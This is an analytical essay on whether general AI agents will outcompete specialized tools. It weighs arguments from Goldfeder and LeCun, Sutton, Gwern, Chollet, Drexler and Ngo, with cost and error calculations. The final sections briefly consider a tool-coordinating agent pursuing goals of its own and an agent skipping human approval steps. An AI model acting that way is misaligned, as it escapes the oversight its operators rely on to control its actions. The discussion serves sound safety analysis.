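No experiment has yet shown whether an agent in an unfamiliar domain does better than a fixed rule with the same tools, so predictions about which will win still rest largely on argument. The case for general agents has five premises:

1. No specialized method is best everywhere.
2. An agent that chooses well gets the benefit of each method.
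3. Skill at choosing carries over to new domains.
4. The gain from choosing exceeds the cost of choosing and of making the tools work together.
5. A collection of tools cannot get the same skill by adding a selector.

The last premise is the weakest, because a collection of tools can include an agent that chooses among them. "Outcompete" is also ambiguous, since an agent could replace specialized tools or win by using them. Most of the evidence for agents comes from cases where they used specialized tools.

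### Why a specialist might win at its own task

No SAT solver, tabular model or language model in the earlier comparisons won on every kind of problem. Both sides accept this, but opponents of general systems add that a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, defend this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They recommend building the strongest possible specialists and, where necessary, combining them through deliberate engineering.

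They argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but these don't favor specialized systems over general ones.

A real general system covers a finite number of tasks, and many of them overlap. Suppose one company spends $1 million on a system for a single task, and another spends $1 billion on a system for 1,000 tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, the larger company also spends $1 million per task and gains nothing from its size. But if half its money goes into abilities that help with every task, such as following instructions or writing code, each task benefits from $500 million of shared work and $500,000 of its own. The specialist then does better only on tasks where the shared abilities help little.

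Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, a problem called negative transfer, because the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its weights in opposite directions. Some developers avoid this by building networks that send each input to a few specialized groups of parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see these designs as an acknowledgment that specialization is necessary, but a user of such a network still has one system for many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system for folding both proteins and laundry could match a protein specialist if it developed specialized parts internally. This makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could credit any generalist's success to its internal specialization.

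Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It was designed and trained specifically for that task, and it was far more accurate than earlier systems. That is good evidence of what a specialized system can achieve. Showing that specialization was the reason for its accuracy would require comparing it with a general system given the same protein data and computing power, and they offer no such comparison.

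The history of AI may favor general methods. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes four fields in which methods that used more computation outperformed systems built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go programs succeeded some 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. Speech recognition and computer vision also shifted toward methods that used more computation. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", such as search and learning, and let the system discover everything else.

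But the chess and Go programs were specialized systems. Kasparov's opponent ran on special hardware and could play only chess. Sutton's examples show that a general way of building systems beats hand-built knowledge, not that one trained system beats many specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore accept his lesson. They expect designers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein model, but they think the model will still benefit from specializing in proteins.

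### Playing chess and inventing it

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about general intelligence in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

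Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he claimed that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately this kind of architecture. He also found it amazing that people were able to invent chess.

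Goldfeder and colleagues respond that finite time, memory and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but Hassabis had already granted that finite systems must specialize, so the two sides disagree mainly about what "general" should mean. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis said current AI systems were "nowhere near" the human level.

Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to the best chess programs, so general intelligence has not made these specialized tools unnecessary. But people wrote those programs, and a beginner who runs one can beat Carlsen. Someone who is bad at a task can still be very good at getting it done by finding or building the right tool.

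### What an agent gains by choosing

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a broad case for agents over tools. Gwern uses "tool" to mean a system that only provides information, such as a map program that suggests a route, and leaves the decision to a person. An agent acts on its own. This distinction is separate from whether a system is specialized or general. A self-driving car is an agent for one domain, while a language model that only answers questions is a tool for many. Gwern's arguments therefore support general agents only if the advantage comes from generality as well as the ability to act.

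The essay argues, in what Gwern calls a trivial proof, that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and only provide information. Where acting helps, the agent can do better. By the same reasoning, an agent with access to several specialized systems can at least equal the best single one, because it could run that system every time.

Gwern adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof applies to the best possible agent, and a real one may be much worse. MLZero, for example, scored lower than AutoGluon, the tool it was using.

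Gwern also argues that choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labeled 0 if it is below an unknown threshold and 1 if it is above. A learner that receives labeled numbers at random needs roughly 100 of them to locate the threshold to within about 0.01. A learner that picks its own numbers can ask about the midpoint of the remaining range each time, and after seven questions that range is 1/128 wide. Similarly, a network can learn which examples to train on or how long to compute on a difficult input.

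Specialized systems can make these gains too. For example, a protein model could propose the laboratory experiment whose result would be most informative. The gains therefore support letting systems act, but they are only a weak reason to make those systems general.

An agent that only picks one tool per problem can't do better than the oracle, and routers, which work this way, have usually gained only a few percentage points. That limit doesn't apply to agents that can rewrite or combine tools, like the ones behind the factoring records.

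### Does the skill carry over to new domains?

An agent's performance in a new domain depends partly on how quickly it learns. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to those tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge.

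By this standard, success in public Kaggle competitions is weak evidence of a transferable skill, since nobody knows how much relevant experience the language models already had. LeCun similarly says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence in the ordinary sense is just efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it.

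However, customers usually pay for skill and care little how a system acquired it. A hospital that needs the same kind of scan read a million times will want the most accurate reader, whether that reader learned from ten examples or ten million. Eric Drexler stresses this separation between learning and competence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), explaining that developers can put enormous amounts of data and computing into building a system, while the finished product needs only enough to do its job and doesn't have to be able to learn. Learning quickly is therefore most valuable where tasks are new or keep changing.

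In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online, in posts that appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. They disagreed partly about how much a system has to learn separately for each domain. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky expected AI to reach a point where its abilities would rise far above everything else within weeks or hours. Such a rise is easier to imagine if competence in most domains comes from one fairly simple general method, because improving that method would help in all those domains at once.

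Hanson expected an advanced AI to be a large, complex system with many separate parts. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) argues that a sudden local rise in AI capability is unlikely because innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a single advance seldom accounts for much of the total progress. Hanson's views, which the research group AI Impacts interviewed him about, include the idea that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that the more specific tools provide most of the value.

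Evidence from language models partly supports both sides. The same network can write search rules for a SAT solver, build models for tabular data and adapt factoring software, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general methods. But it learned to do so from an enormous amount of human writing, and the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* did far better on Kaggle competitions after building up skills from earlier ones. Both facts fit Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. An agent's skill at choosing methods therefore probably carries over best to domains that people have already written about. Those domains include a lot of economically valuable work, but the third premise requires skill that carries over more widely.

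### What choosing and integrating cost

Removing people from a process can make it much faster. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains from speeding up one of its parts. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a person's approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the speed. Going any faster requires removing the person. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first helped a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. Gwern reports that from about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the opposing team's human.

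However, a fixed pipeline can also run without people, and it doesn't have to stop to decide what to do next, so speed is an advantage of automation in general. It favors agents over fixed pipelines when a task requires decisions that nobody could have programmed in advance.

Agents also have more opportunities to go wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat LeCun's argument that errors in language models accumulate exponentially with the length of their output. If each step has an independent probability e of being wrong, then

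probability that all n steps are right = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, a task of 100 steps would succeed only 37% of the time. But this calculation assumes that nothing corrects the errors, and agents such as iML often repair theirs. Repairs work best when an error makes the program crash. An agent may never detect that it chose an unsuitable method if the method still produces plausible answers.

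For a company deciding whether to build a specialist, the main considerations are how often it would use the specialist and how costly errors are. The specialist pays for itself after

number of tasks = fixed cost / (errors avoided per task × cost of an error + saving in running cost per task)

Suppose a specialist costs $500,000 to build and 1 cent per task to run. The table shows how many tasks it must do to break even with a general model.

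| General model's cost per task | Specialist's lead in accuracy | Cost of an error | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cents | 2 percentage points | $10 | 1.7 million |
| 2 cents | 2 percentage points | $10 | 2.4 million |
| 2 cents | 1 percentage point | $10 | 4.5 million |
| 11 cents | 2 percentage points | $1,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 cents | 2 percentage points | $1,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 cents | 1 percentage point | $1,000 | 50,000 |

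A cheaper general model makes a specialist noticeably harder to justify when each error costs $10, but the general model's price hardly matters when each error costs $1,000. At that level, a specialist that is only one or two points more accurate is worth building even for a fairly small number of tasks. In fields where errors are this expensive, general models threaten specialists mainly by becoming more accurate.

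Better general agents could also increase the number of specialists by making them cheaper to build. For example, Sergazinov and colleagues' agent wrote useful new parts for a tabular network for about $10. If agents reduced the fixed cost in the first row of the table from $500,000 to $5,000, the specialist would pay for itself after about 17,000 tasks instead of 1.7 million. Sutton expects the cost of computation to keep falling exponentially, which would make both general models and specialists cheaper to train.

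### Can a collection of tools add the same skill?

Drexler thinks a collection of tools can match a general agent, because coordinating tools is itself a service that a tool can provide. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each perform a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a part. Some coordinate the others, and some develop new services when the existing ones are not enough. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to cover everything "general" covers in "artificial general intelligence", so someone who thinks a general agent could do more must argue that his model is not feasible.

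Drexler suggests training a network to represent each task and each service as a list of numbers, with tasks placed close to the services that do them well. The system would then send a new task to one of the closest services. If none was close enough, a broader service would train a new one, which would be slow and expensive the first time. If that failed, the task would go to a still broader system that could search for new designs and training methods. He mentions algorithm selection as an established field of research on matching tasks to services.

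The first step is essentially nearest-neighbour routing and has the same limits. A collection with only this kind of selector couldn't change its approach after seeing a result, as an agent can. But a collection could also include an agent as one of its services and let that agent coordinate the others. Gwern's proof works in this direction too, because a collection that contains the agent can do everything the agent can. The fifth premise is therefore true only of collections with simple selectors.

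Drexler cites human organizations as evidence that coordinated specialists work well. Companies divide work among people with different knowledge and so do things that no individual could. He also describes a translation network in which one component sends each sentence fragment to a few "experts" out of thousands. The experts started with the same design and specialized during training, and this arrangement let the network's capacity grow a thousandfold. The network is good evidence for dividing labor but weaker evidence for combining separately built services, because it learned its own division of labor.

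That difference is central to the objections in Ngo (2019), *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Ngo is sympathetic to Drexler's prediction that AI services will be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. But he expects unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, partly because many tasks do not divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it, and he does not see how separate services for understanding and writing could share that work.

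Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each part of a system does and how the parts connect, because networks that learn their own structure have outperformed human designs. He does not object to systems having separate parts. He also points out that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, merging them would be more efficient, and a merged system that could quickly learn new tasks would effectively be a general agent.

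Drexler answers part of this objection in his report. A translation service could use broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry and still only translate, so services can share knowledge without becoming one agent. Current systems partly fit both views. Developers use the same general language models in many products, as Ngo's point about shared abilities suggests, but the agents they build on those models still call separate specialized programs. Drexler and Ngo mainly disagree about who should design the connections between the parts, and the evidence on selection so far does not settle this.

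### Replacing tools, directing them or doing without an agent

Even if agents become much better at choosing methods, three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | What does the specialized work | Who decides the steps | Where people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent replaces the tools | The agent's own network | The agent | The agent's training and its answers |
| An agent directs the tools | Separate specialized systems | The agent, during the task | Each tool and each request to it |
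| A fixed pipeline runs the tools | Separate specialized systems | People, in advance | The whole pipeline before use |

Replacement has the least support, and Rezaee's review found no general evidence for it. If it happened, developers of general models would presumably take income that now goes to the makers of specialized tools. Oversight would also be harder in some ways because, in Drexler's account, a single agent hides functions that separate services would expose. People can test each separate service, limit the information it receives and have competing systems check its work. To oversee a single agent, they would have to rely more on controlling its training and examining its answers.

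The evidence from machine-learning agents and the factoring records best fits agents that direct tools. In that case, toolmakers keep a market, though the agent's developer may gain influence over which tools people use. Hanson describes the services Drexler envisions as often coming from separate firms, which would spread the gains more widely. Drexler thinks automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization.

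People can record an agent's requests to its tools and refuse some of them. But Ngo warns that the system coordinating the tools may be dangerous even if every tool is safe. To combine tools for arbitrary tasks, it would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the tools to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, but doubts that such a system could compete. Drexler lists agent-like behavior arising from interactions among services as a risk that needs more research.

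A fixed pipeline is enough when the problems stay similar. SATzilla follows a preset sequence of solvers, features and predictions without an agent, and AutoGluon now uses the same collection of models for every dataset. Drexler expects developers to match some tasks to services in advance and leave other matches until a task arrives. Goldfeder and colleagues also want people to engineer the coordination between specialists. Users with large, stable workloads gain most from a fixed pipeline because they can test the entire system before relying on it. But someone has to redesign it when the problems change.

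Competition may still push users toward agents with more freedom. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people ultimately want results rather than advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that AI companies are building more agent-like systems because users want them. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company would then have little reason to keep the executive in charge, and separate systems could merge into one that pursues a goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

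Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions. Speed matters for tactical choices, but quality matters more for strategy, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also present excellent options to a person. He and Ngo could each be right about different decisions, because the delay from keeping a person involved depends on how often the system has to wait. Suppose a task has 100 steps of one minute each, and a human approval takes ten minutes. Approving every step makes the task 11 times as long. If only one step spends money or cannot be undone, approving just that step makes the task 10% longer. This works only if a rule outside the agent identifies that step, since an agent that decides when to ask could skip the approval.
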